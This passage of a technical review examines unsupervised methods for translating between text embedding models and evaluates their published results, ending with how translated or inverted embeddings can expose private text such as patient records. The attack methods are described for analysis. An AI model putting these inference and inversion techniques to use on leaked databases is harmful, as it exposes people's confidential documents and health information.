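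| Translator | Cooking | Baking | Tax law | Losses that detect an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns everything by 90° | 90° | 120° | 210° | None |
| Swaps cooking and tax law | 210° | 120° | 90° | Pairwise similarity |
| Turns everything by 45° | 45° | 75° | 165° | Adversarial |
| Sends everything to one place | 120° | 120° | 120° | All three |

The swap produces exactly the right cloud, and swapping back returns every text to its original position, so neither the adversarial loss nor the cycle loss detects it. But it changes the angle between cooking and baking from 30° in model 1 to 90°. The 45° turn is reversible and preserves every similarity, but it puts texts where model 2 never puts any.

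The example also shows that none of the losses can detect a wrong translation when the topics are arranged symmetrically. If model 1 had placed the topics at 0°, 30° and 60°, the arrangement would be its own mirror image, and a translator that swapped cooking and tax law would satisfy all the losses and still be wrong.

### Results on ordinary text

Jha and colleagues tested five text embedding models with 109 to 278 million parameters. GTR is built on the pretrained transformer T5, Granite on RoBERTa, and GTE, E5 and Stella on BERT. The training texts came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They trained each translator on a million passages of 64 tokens embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. Training each translator took one to seven days.

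For the test, they translated the embeddings of 65,536 passages in batches of 8,192, and checked whether each translation was closer to the correct target embedding than to the 8,191 others. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.00 across the 20 directions. It was 0.99 from Granite to GTR, for example, compared with 0.00 without translation.

Six of the 20 directions are between the three models built on BERT. These add little evidence that vec2vec can discover a correspondence, because top-1 accuracy was already 0.99 or 1.00 without any translation. This suggests that the three models started from the same pretrained weights. Translation still moved the vectors closer to their targets, raising the cosine similarity between Stella and E5 from 0.38 to 0.86.

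Accuracy in the other 14 directions, which are the real test, also ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. The two lowest scores were both for translation between GTR and E5. Random guessing would be right about once in 8,000 tries, so these results are strong evidence that the models share fine structure as well as broad topics. Accuracy would probably be lower with more candidates, just as neighbour overlap was lower in Koepke and colleagues' larger collections.

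### Why a high cosine can mean nothing

Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine between each translation and its target, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. On its own, this number says very little, as their comparison with optimal transport shows. Optimal transport pairs up two collections at the lowest total cost. It had an easier task than vec2vec, because it received the correct target embeddings in shuffled order and only had to match them. Jha and colleagues tried four solvers and kept the one that ranked the correct targets highest. From GTR to E5, the two methods compare as follows:

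| Method | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Average rank of the correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.9 |
| Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0.00 | 4,066 |

A random order would give an average rank of about 4,096. The two methods have the same cosines, although one usually finds the right text and the other does no better than guessing.

The reason is that many models' embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Let m be the average of the target embeddings, each of length 1. The average cosine between two random targets is ‖m‖², and a translator that always returned m would have an average cosine of ‖m‖ with the correct embeddings. The transport results look much like these two cases. With E5 as the target, the cosine is 0.68 for one source model and 0.83 for the other three, which is close to the square root of 0.68, about 0.82. Two of those three, GTE and GTR, have the same cosine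 even though transport matched essentially every text from GTE and almost none from GTR.

Top-1 accuracy can also be high when the cosine is relatively low. From GTE to GTR, vec2vec had a cosine of only 0.75 but a top-1 accuracy of 0.91. A cosine is informative only when compared with the usual cosine between unrelated texts in the same model.

The transport baseline is also a weak comparison for vec2vec. Three of its four solvers compare source and target vectors coordinate by coordinate, which makes sense only when the two models already share coordinates, as the BERT models do. The fourth, Gromov–Wasserstein, compares distances within each space instead. The baseline's failure across different base models therefore doesn't show that matching methods in general can't solve the problem.

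### Tweets, medical records and CLIP

Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to two other kinds of text without retraining. On 800 tweets, the results were nearly as good as before. Most directions had a top-1 accuracy above 0.9, and the lowest, from GTR to E5, was 0.53. High scores are a little easier to reach here because there were only 800 candidates.

On 8,192 hospital records from the MIMIC dataset, accuracy fell sharply. Between models with different base transformers it ranged from 0.01 to 0.60:

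| Direction | Wikipedia passages | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Stella to GTR | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| GTR to Stella | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the average cosine fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, while accuracy fell almost to zero. The correct record still had an average rank of about 1,414, much better than chance, so the translation placed records in roughly the right area.

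In four of the six directions between BERT models, the translated records matched less often than the untranslated ones. From GTE to E5, accuracy was 0.98 without translation and 0.54 with it. These embeddings already matched well before translation, so at least part of the loss comes from vec2vec rather than from differences between the models. Training a flexible network on Wikipedia passages does not ensure that it translates well in parts of the embedding space where few of those passages fall. Retraining on medical text would show how much of the loss in the other directions has the same cause.

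The last test paired each of the five models with CLIP. The inputs were still Wikipedia passages, so this was translation between two text encoders, one of them trained alongside an image encoder. Results varied widely:

| Other model | Into CLIP | Out of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Stella | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GTR | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| E5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The failure with GTE is odd, because GTE translates to Granite with an accuracy of 0.95 and Granite translates to CLIP with an accuracy of 0.35. Running these two translators in sequence might connect GTE to CLIP better than the direct translator did, although the first one's errors would carry over into the second. If it did, that would mean the GTE and CLIP spaces share enough structure for translation and the direct translator failed to capture it.

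### Removing parts and reducing the data

To find out which parts of vec2vec matter, Jha and colleagues removed them from the translator between GTE and GTR:

| Version | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| Without the pairwise-similarity loss | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| Without the cycle loss | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| Without either | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
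| Without the latent discriminators | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
| Without tuned settings | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* concludes that every component appears critical, but the experiments did not remove the reconstruction loss, so its contribution is unknown. In the last row, a complete vec2vec with poorly chosen settings fails as badly as one with a missing part. Removing a loss may also change which settings work best.

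The results could also depend on the random seed. Jha and colleagues count nine extra translators for these five changes and four smaller datasets, which suggests that each change got one run. In the instructions for their published code, *Vec2Vec*, they warn that training is very unstable, especially between models with different base transformers, and that users may need to try several seeds. A single failed run can't show whether the missing part was necessary or the seed was bad.

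In the data experiment, they kept a million GTR embeddings and reduced the number of GTE embeddings, the side that stands for the leaked database:

| GTE embeddings | Top-1 accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 500,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,462 |

The translator usually finds the right passage when trained on 50,000 embeddings, but almost never when trained on 10,000. Even with the smallest dataset, it ranked the right passage much better than chance, so it learned the rough layout of the embedding space without the detail. These results come from one pair of models.

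### Testing the strong hypothesis

Jha and colleagues see their results as support for what they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks trained with the same objective and on the same kind of input, but with different data and architectures, converge on a universal latent space, and a program can learn to translate between their representations without paired examples. On the project page for *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, they make the stronger claim that all encoders learn nearly the same representations, whatever their architecture or training data.

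There is good evidence that translation can be learned without paired embeddings. vec2vec did this between T5-, BERT- and RoBERTa-based models, and its training could not have produced accuracies above 0.8 unless the models' embeddings formed clouds with closely similar shapes.

Choosing the best of several runs, which Jha and colleagues did because of the instability, doesn't undermine this. Even if they chose by checking the correct pairs, picking one run out of ten supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information, far too little to match thousands of passages. The choice matters more in practice, because someone with only a leaked database couldn't measure accuracy and would need a score that works without pairs, like the one Conneau and colleagues used for words. Jha and colleagues don't state how they picked the best run.

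The claim of a universal space has weaker support. Jha and colleagues trained a separate translator, with its own latent space, for each pair of models. Within each space, the two models' latent vectors for the same text were very close. This shows that any two of the models can be mapped into a shared space, but doesn't establish that a single space works for all of them. A stronger test would train one backbone on several models, freeze it, and then fit only the adapters for a model not used in that training. The sample is also small and fairly uniform, with five text encoders of modest size, three of which probably share their starting weights.

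The most important limitation is that both sets of training passages came from Natural Questions. No passage appeared in both sets, but they had the same mix of topics, styles and lengths, and the adversarial loss relies on this. If 10% of the leaked documents were about cooking, but 40% of the texts that the person embeds with M₂ were, the translator would have to place many documents about other subjects among the recipes to make the two clouds match. The pairwise-similarity loss would penalize this, so the result would depend on the balance between the two losses.

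The experiments on tweets and medical records don't test this situation. The translators had already trained on a million Wikipedia passages embedded by the supposedly unknown model before they received the new text. Someone who obtained a hospital's embeddings would have to train on those embeddings and guess what sort of text to embed with M₂. Conneau and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia with other web text suggests that this guess matters, but the evidence is indirect because their choice of text changed the word vectors themselves.

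Failures of vec2vec are harder to interpret than successes. Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound and expect better training methods to improve them, and the case of GTE and CLIP suggests they are right about at least some of the failures. But if every failure can be blamed on training, no vec2vec experiment can count against the hypothesis. Comparing the shapes of two models' spaces directly, by fitting the best map on known pairs, would help. If that map also fails, the spaces differ, as they seem to for English and Chinese. If it works where vec2vec fails, the spaces share the structure and the adversarial training failed to find it.

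## Translation by matching clusters

vec2vec's adversarial training takes days and often fails. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found that clustering and the Procrustes formula give translations about as accurate, and often more accurate, in less than ten minutes on an ordinary CPU. mini-vec2vec also restricts the translator to a linear map that is close to a rotation, so its success is stronger evidence of a shared geometry than that of vec2vec's nonlinear networks.

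### From clusters to a rotation

mini-vec2vec starts from two collections of embeddings, one from each model. The texts behind them are of the same kind, but no text appears in both. The procedure is:

1. Subtract each collection's average vector and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each collection into 20 clusters of nearby vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The average of a cluster is its centre.
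3. Match the 20 centres in one space to the 20 in the other by comparing how similar the centres are to one another within each space.
4. Use the matched centres as anchors and describe every text by its cosines with them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times and join the results, which gives a list of 600 cosines per text.
6. Pair each of the first model's vectors with the average of the 50 vectors from the second model that have the most similar lists.
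7. Fit an orthogonal map to these pseudo-pairs with the Procrustes formula.
8. Refine the map.

The method matches clusters first because individual texts have no counterparts in the other collection. If both collections contain many passages about football, both spaces should have a football cluster, even though the passages differ. For the same reason, each pseudo-pair uses the averaged embeddings of 50 texts instead of a single partner. k-means gives somewhat different clusters each time, and some of the matches will be wrong, but repeating the process thirty times reduces the effect of these errors.

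The refinement repeats a simple loop 50 to 100 times. The program maps a sample of 10,000 vectors into the second space, averages the 50 nearest vectors there for each, fits a new orthogonal map W_new to these pairs, and moves the current map halfway towards it:

W ← ½W + ½W_new

Finally, the program divides the first space into 500 clusters, maps their centres into the second space, and uses the mapped centres as starting points for clustering there. It then updates the map once more from the 500 pairs of centres. The average of two rotations is not generally a rotation, so the final map is only approximately orthogonal.

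### The quadratic assignment problem

To match the centres, the program compares two tables of cosines. Let S_ij be the similarity between centres i and j in the first space, and S′_kl the similarity between centres k and l in the second. The quadratic assignment problem is to find the one-to-one matching π that maximises

Σ_i Σ_j S_ij S′_{π(i)π(j)}

The sum is large when pairs of centres that are similar in one space are matched to pairs that are similar in the other. The value of matching one centre therefore depends on where all the others go, unlike in an ordinary assignment problem, where each match has a fixed value and fast algorithms find the best set. No known fast method solves every case of this harder problem, and twenty centres allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings. Dar used a search that keeps swapping partners as long as the sum rises, ran it from 30 starting points, and kept the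 best result.

With only three clusters, we can check every matching by hand. Suppose the similarities in the first model are 0.90 between clusters A and B, 0.20 between A and C, and 0.40 between B and C. In the second model, they are 0.21 between clusters 1 and 2, 0.88 between 1 and 3, and 0.41 between 2 and 3. A and B are the closest pair in the first model, and 1 and 3 are the closest in the second, so C should match 2. C is closer to B than to A, and 2 is closer to 3 than to 1, so B matches 3 and A matches 1.

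The formula gives the same answer. The table includes each pair of clusters once and omits each cluster's similarity to itself, which is always 1. The last column repeats the calculation with AC and BC both set to 0.30.

| Matching | Total | Total if AC = BC = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| A–1, B–2, C–3 | 0.529 | 0.576 |
| A–1, B–3, C–2 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| A–2, B–1, C–3 | 0.623 | 0.576 |
| A–2, B–3, C–1 | 0.763 | 0.696 |
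| A–3, B–1, C–2 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| A–3, B–2, C–1 | 0.629 | 0.696 |

When AC equals BC, swapping A and B leaves the first model's table unchanged, so every matching has the same total as another matching. The program can still match C to 2, but it can't determine whether A or B belongs with 1. A fourth cluster would break the tie if it were closer to A than to B and the second model had the same difference. Even without the symmetry, the correct matching's total is only 0.04 better than the next best, so fairly small errors in the similarities could reverse the result.

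### Accuracy with far less data

Dar used the same five text embedding models as Jha and colleagues and took 60,000 passages from Natural Questions. After setting aside 8,192 for testing, this left about 26,000 per model, compared with vec2vec's million. These are some of the results, next to the ones Jha and colleagues published:

| Direction | Top-1, vec2vec | Top-1, mini-vec2vec | Average rank, vec2vec | Average rank, mini-vec2vec |
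|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| GTE to GTR | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2.64 | 1.04 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 2.88 | 1.06 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.82 | 0.96 | 2.56 | 1.10 |
| Stella to GTR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

In 19 of the 20 directions, mini-vec2vec's accuracy was higher than vec2vec's or within 0.01 of it. Since a nearly orthogonal map translates well between GTR and E5, vec2vec's lower scores for this pair came from its training rather than from a difference in geometry.

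Three runs in each direction gave almost identical results, although the first rough maps varied. The exception was the GTR and GTE pair, for which using 20 clusters often led to a worse solution, with about 90% top-1 accuracy. Dar used 30 clusters for this pair, which made such failures rarer. Someone without matched test passages would not have known to change the number of clusters.

### Alternating between matching and rotation

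mini-vec2vec's clusters make a difficult problem smaller. Gromov–Wasserstein matching tackles the full problem by matching individual vectors according to their similarities within each space. It looks for a transport plan T, in which T_ij is the share of weight that goes from item i in one collection to item j in the other, and maximises

Σ_{i,i′} Σ_{j,j′} (x_i·x_i′)(y_j·y_j′) T_ij T_i′j′

If every item must have exactly one partner, this is the quadratic assignment problem with thousands of items.

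Wasserstein Procrustes adds the rotation to the search. It looks for an orthogonal map Q and a transport plan T that together minimise

Σ_i Σ_j T_ij ‖Qx_i − y_j‖²

Finding the rotation Q and the matching at once is hard, but each is easy to find if the other is known. A standard assignment algorithm finds the best matching for a fixed Q, and the Procrustes formula gives the best Q for a fixed matching, so a program can alternate between the two. But if it starts from a random rotation, most of the first matches are wrong, the next rotation fits those wrong matches, and the search settles on a poor solution.

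*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) solved this by starting from matched clusters. Its method, GeoWarP, draws 10,000 vectors from each collection, forms 30 clusters in each, and finds the matching of centres with the highest CKA, which is again a quadratic assignment problem. It does this 30 times and combines the results into a rough one-to-one matching of individual vectors, from which it computes a first rotation with the Procrustes formula. Then, for 100 rounds, it draws new batches of 10,000, matches them one to one under the current rotation, and computes a new rotation from the matches. When the spaces have different dimensions, GeoWarP places the smaller one inside the larger without changing any lengths or angles.

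The one-to-one rule replaces mini-vec2vec's averages of 50 neighbours. It also prevents hubs from becoming the partners of thousands of source vectors.

Schnaus and colleagues measured accuracy by FOSCTTM, the average fraction of candidates that lie closer to a translated vector than its true match does. A perfect translator scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. They compared the rough matchings between GTR and GTE before any refinement. Gromov–Wasserstein matching on 1,024 individual passages scored 0.46 from a random start and 0.53 from a uniform one, no better than guessing. mini-vec2vec's matched clusters scored between 0.07 and 0.08, and GeoWarP's scored 0.000. GeoWarP differs from mini-vec2vec here mainly in using a better solver for the assignment problem.

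### When nothing shows which run succeeded

Schnaus and colleagues then ran vec2vec, mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP on ten directions between the same five text models, with 250,000 passages per side and five random seeds. GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 0.0000 in nine of the ten and 0.0002 in the tenth. vec2vec was at or near chance in five, and its best average was 0.14. The table gives the average rank of the correct passage among 8,192:

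| Direction | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | GeoWarP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 3,335 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GTE to E5 | 2,345 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Stella to GTE | 1,143 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTR to E5 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GTR to GTE | 4,333 | 20.6 | 1.1 |

These vec2vec results are far worse than the published ones. The smaller dataset probably isn't the whole reason, since Jha and colleagues still reached 0.85 top-1 accuracy with 100,000 embeddings on one side. The rerun may have used less suitable settings. It also averaged over seeds, while Jha and colleagues advise users to try several seeds, so the average rank of 2,345 could come from a mix of good runs and very bad ones. Training must have failed in at least some cases, because embeddings from GTE and E5 match 99% of the time without any translation.

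Without matched pairs, nobody can directly tell which run was good, so the average matters more than the best result. Schnaus and colleagues point this out about mini-vec2vec's results from GTR to GTE, where the average rank of 20.6 had a standard deviation of 36.5 across seeds. This spread suggests that one run was much worse than the others. Even that run probably ranked the right passage near the top, so the harm would be modest, whereas a failed vec2vec translator is usually worthless.

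One possible remedy is to keep the run that best fits the two clouds together. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, rely on this. Their method scores a rotation Q by

J(Q) = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j exp(−θ_ij² / 2σ²)

where θ_ij is the angle between the rotated vector Qx_i and the target vector y_j, m and n are the sizes of the two collections, and σ sets how close two vectors must be to count. The score is high when dense regions of one cloud land on dense regions of the other. The program starts from a random rotation, adjusts it to raise the score, and keeps the best of 50 attempts.

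Narayanaswamy and colleagues used the result to stitch pairs of image classifiers with the same design. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the stitched network scored 96.6%, compared with 96.8% when the program was given the matching vectors. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 72.8% and 73.5%, and on CIFAR-100 they were 31.2% and 34.5%. This stitch is fitted without labels or matched pairs, so unlike the stitches in Smith and colleagues' experiments, it can't learn the task by itself. The method is less successful in more complicated spaces. For word vectors and CLIP embeddings, Narayanaswamy and colleagues often still needed anchors, and they expect symmetry to limit any method of this kind.

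### Matching photographs to captions

Two text models are fairly easy to match. Schnaus and colleagues also tried to match seven vision models with three language models using MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They fitted each map on one half of the photographs and the captions of the other half, so no photograph's own caption was available. They tested the maps on 40,504 new photographs and their captions.

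GeoWarP's average FOSCTTM over the 21 pairs of models was 0.154. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, and vec2vec was close to chance. CLIP, which did learn from matched pairs, scored 0.0006. On average, GeoWarP ranked about 6,200 wrong captions ahead of the right one, and CLIP ranked about 24 ahead of it.

Even so, the maps let the vision models classify CIFAR-10 images by comparing them with written class names, with an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. Matching also worked when the photographs and captions came from different datasets, although the average FOSCTTM rose to 0.236. GeoWarP therefore doesn't need the photographs and captions to describe the same set of scenes.

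A few matched examples help a great deal. When Schnaus and colleagues gave GeoWarP up to 20 of them for one pair of models, its FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method with the same examples. With 1,000 examples, an ordinary orthogonal map fitted to them was almost as good as GeoWarP.

CKA predicts much of the variation in success. Across the vision and language models and four datasets, it explained 73% of the variance in FOSCTTM, compared with 40% for neighbour overlap. Schnaus and colleagues found a similar relationship across 14 pairings from other fields, such as gene expression, brain scans and galaxy images. There CKA explained 69%. They used a version of CKA that corrects the bias towards high scores in wide layers. Some of the 14 results were:

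| Pairing | CKA | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of atomic structures | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Two text models | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Tissue images and gene expression | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Gene expression and surface proteins in cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Galaxy images and galaxy spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Matching was close to chance for every pairing with a CKA of 0.25 or less. A high CKA is less informative. The brain scans and the tissue images have the same CKA, but matching worked well only for the brain scans. CKA can explain a result afterwards, but computing it requires matched examples, so someone without them can't use it to decide whether to trust a map.

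### Pooling several encoders

A vision model's geometry reflects both the images and the peculiarities of that model. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) reduced the effect of these peculiarities with ConsensusAlign, a method that combines several encoders. The method can pair vectors from different vision models because the models can process the same photographs, even though nobody knows which caption belongs to which photograph.

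ConsensusAlign concatenates all the vision models' vectors for a photograph and reduces the result to 768 dimensions with principal component analysis. It does the same with the language models' vectors for the captions. GeoWarP's search then finds a single rotation, the bridge, between the pooled image space and the pooled text space. To connect one vision model to one language model, ConsensusAlign fits an orthogonal map from each model to its pooled space and combines these maps with the bridge. Translating a new image therefore requires only one vision model and a fixed matrix.

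Pooling averages the models' tables of pairwise similarities. This keeps the relations that most models share and partly cancels the peculiarities of individual models. The two pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, while the 21 individual pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.68.

Yin and colleagues ran each method with five seeds, which gives 105 combinations of model pair and seed. They counted a map as a failure if its FOSCTTM was above 0.05. GeoWarP failed in 68 of the 105 combinations and had an average error of 0.1457, while ConsensusAlign failed in none and had an average error of 0.0099. The next table compares the methods on the COCO test set. The CLIP figure is from Schnaus and colleagues, and the last column is FOSCTTM multiplied by the number of wrong captions.

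| Method | Captioned images used | FOSCTTM | Wrong captions ahead of the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0 | 0.478 | 19,400 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0 | 0.230 | 9,300 |
| GeoWarP | 0 | 0.146 | 5,900 |
| ConsensusAlign | 0 | 0.0099 | 400 |
| Orthogonal map | 41,391 | 0.0036 | 150 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.0006 | 24 |

GeoWarP's 105 maps without a failure are evidence of only five successful searches, because all 21 maps from one seed share the same bridge. This is the second rerun in which vec2vec has done poorly. It used the adapted version that Schnaus and colleagues released, and all 105 maps failed. Vec2vec also failed between the pooled spaces, where GeoWarP's search succeeded.

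ConsensusAlign can fail if there are too few encoders or some are unusual. When Yin and colleagues pooled two vision models with a single language model, five of the six searches failed. Adding two versions of an encoder whose geometry differed from the rest made four of five runs fail, until the researchers gave less weight to encoders that disagreed with the others. The method also needs enough data, and it failed on two datasets with only about 4,000 and 7,000 items per side.

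The two collections must also cover similar subjects. Yin and colleagues removed the captions that mentioned animals, about 22% of the total, but kept the photographs. The average FOSCTTM rose from about 0.01 to between 0.044 and 0.060. When they also removed the captions that mentioned vehicles and food, every map failed. The vec2vec work had no direct test of this. The results suggest that someone who guesses the subject matter of a hidden collection badly will get a bad translator.

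When the subjects do match, pooling can work very well. Yin and colleagues matched five English sentence encoders with five Chinese ones, using separate halves of a collection of translated TED talks. The top-ranked Chinese sentence out of 3,000 candidates was the correct translation 89.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for maps fitted on known translations. Matching the encoders one pair at a time failed for 15 of the 25 pairs. English and Chinese word vectors had much less similar shapes in Conneau and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments also used a harder test, which required choosing among 200,000 words.

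### Finding bad maps without pairs

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the score that the pairwise search maximises can identify good maps. For each pair of models, they used this score to compare the search's failed map with the better map from ConsensusAlign. When the failed map was moderately bad, the better map scored higher in 44 of 48 cases, so the search had missed it. When the failed map was close to chance, the better map scored higher in only 2 of 17 cases. More restarts would not help where the worse map has the higher score.

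The problem is worse for radiology images with their reports and for molecules with their descriptions. An orthogonal map fitted on known molecule–description pairs had a FOSCTTM of 0.056, so a good map exists. That map scored only 0.27 on the search's own measure, while the map the search found without pairs scored 0.52 but matched molecules to descriptions at chance level. When Yin and colleagues started the search from the good map, five rounds raised its score to 0.47 but worsened its FOSCTTM to 0.19. A search without pairs can therefore fail even when a rotation connects the two spaces.

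The alternative check tests whether other models support the same matches. To test a map between one vision model and one language model, the program takes 12 separately fitted maps between other models, averages their similarity scores for 5,000 photographs and 5,000 captions, and finds the best one-to-one matching. The agreement is the fraction of photographs to which the tested map assigns the same caption as this matching. Random matchings would agree on 0.02% of them. None of the captions belongs to any of the photographs, but good maps should still pair each photograph with the same caption.

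On 161 maps, of which 124 had failed, the check had an AUROC of 0.974, so a failed map almost always had lower agreement than a good one. The search's own score had an AUROC of 0.873. But the 12 maps often involved close relatives of the models under test, such as another size of DINOv2. When Yin and colleagues excluded relatives, the check's AUROC fell to 0.798, below that of the search's own score. Having fewer maps to compare with explains only part of this drop, since random selections of the same size averaged 0.903.

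The check also has no single threshold that works for every dataset. A threshold chosen on COCO worked perfectly for the English and Chinese encoders, but on a smaller collection it rejected 13 of 20 good maps. For molecules, it rejected the good maps along with the bad ones, because all the maps the check relied on had failed. Low agreement is therefore a reason to distrust a map, but not proof that the map is wrong.

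The pooling and the check both need vectors from several encoders for the same hidden texts. A leaked database normally contains vectors from only one encoder, so someone working with it would have to depend on a single search and its score.

### What a successful rotation shows

The evidence is now strong that the spaces of text models differ mainly by a rotation. GeoWarP's map is exactly orthogonal, so it can't stretch or bend one space to fit the other, and it had no matched pairs to overfit. Its success shows that the angles between passages are similar enough across models to identify individual passages, at least after the program removes the average vector and differences in length.

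The agreement is still far from exact. In Dar's experiments, the average cosine between a translated vector and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71, and a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. These values aren't comparable with vec2vec's, because centring the vectors (subtracting their average) lowers the cosines. The right passage usually ranks first anyway, because most other passages have cosines near 0 after centring. Errors of this size might be a problem for a later network that needs the precise vector.

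The geometry shared between images and text is coarser. Schnaus and colleagues sorted photographs and captions into joint clusters and found that relations between clusters were much more similar across the vision and language models than relations between items within a cluster. By most of their measures, ten principal components contained nearly all of this similarity.

They connected a language model to an image generator that had never seen any text, which made the missing detail visible. Without known pairs, the system usually drew the right kind of object and scene for a caption but often left out finer details. In an automatic test that asks questions about each caption and looks for the answers in the picture, real photographs scored 87%, these images 59%, and images made with an arbitrary map 24%. With 100 known pairs, the system's score rose to 69%.

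## What translated embeddings reveal about private text

Many companies store embeddings of their documents with an outside database provider, often assuming that these lists of numbers reveal little about the texts. vec2vec applies to a leak in which someone obtains only the vectors, without the texts or the encoder. Those vectors show which texts are similar, but not what any of them is about. After translating them into a known model's space, that person can infer what a text is about by running the known model on other texts and seeing which ones land near its translated vector.

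Translated embeddings can expose private text in two ways. Attribute inference identifies a specific property of a text, such as its topic. Someone embeds a list of possible labels with the known model and picks those closest to the translated vector. Inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the text itself, which is harder because names, dates and amounts depend on small differences between vectors that an approximate translation can lose.

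### Inversion with the encoder or with known pairs

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, a method for reconstructing a text from its embedding. One network guesses the text from the embedding. The guess is then embedded with the same encoder, and a second network revises it to bring its embedding closer to the target. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Training it took 5 million passages embedded by that encoder.

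In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, vec2text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization. The health texts were requests to a chatbot, not clinical notes, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover.

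Later methods need much less data. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, which needs no training for each new encoder. A language model proposes continuations of a text, and the program keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. ZSinvert recovers text less exactly than vec2text and still has to query the encoder.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (*ALGEN*, 2025) trained a text generator for their own model's embeddings, then used pairs of texts and target-encoder embeddings to fit a linear map into that model's space. They scored the reconstructed texts by ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, from 0 to 100. With 1,000 pairs, ROUGE-L was between 38 and 46 for six encoders, compared with 54 for their own model's embeddings. With a single pair it was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors,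 though they describe one pair as enough for a partly successful attack.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares inversion methods and finds that each requires either access to the encoder or a set of leaked pairs. Zero2Text, a 2026 method, needs no pairs but still queries the encoder. vec2vec needs neither, but an attacker still has to invert the translated vectors with a method designed for the known model.

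### Topics of tweets and diseases in patient records

Jha and colleagues tested attribute inference on two datasets. The first was 800 tweets, each labeled with one or more of 19 topics. They chose the topic closest to each translated embedding and counted it as correct if the tweet had that topic. The second was 8,192 hospital records with invented patient names, each labeled from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. For each record, they took the ten descriptions closest to the translated embedding and counted a success if at least one applied.

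The table compares translated embeddings with untranslated ones, and with embeddings that the known model produced from the original texts:

| Unknown model to known model | Tweets, translated | Tweets, untranslated | Tweets, known model's own | Records, translated | Records, untranslated | Records, known model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | 32% | 9% | 34% | 36% | 13% | 100% |
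| GTR to E5 | 30% | 4% | 31% | 9% | 9% | 97% |
| GTE to Granite | 37% | 4% | 30% | 18% | 11% | 76% |
| Stella to GTE (both BERT) | 38% | 36% | 34% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| GTE to E5 (both BERT) | 37% | 30% | 31% | 37% | 63% | 97% |

On tweets, translated embeddings scored higher than untranslated ones in all 20 directions, and often higher than the known model's own embeddings. Translation can't add information about a tweet, so the higher scores probably mean the translated embeddings happened to lie closer to the right labels. Matching tweets to topic names is also a weak method, since it was right at most 34% of the time even with the known model's own embeddings.

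The medical results show much less leakage. Between models with different base transformers, translated embeddings scored 9% to 36%, untranslated embeddings 3% to 20%, and the known model's own embeddings 76% to 100%. Translation helped in 12 of these 14 directions, but usually recovered only a small part of what the known model's own embeddings would reveal. Untranslated embeddings did better in all six directions between BERT models, so someone who knew the models were related would learn more by skipping the translation.

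Jha and colleagues report that their method preserved rare concepts such as "alveolar periostitis", which never appeared in the translator's training data. However, they don't give a baseline score for always guessing the ten most common diseases. Many hospital patients have the same few conditions, so this strategy might do well without using the embeddings. The medical scores therefore don't show how often the method reveals something specific to one patient.

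### Reconstructed emails

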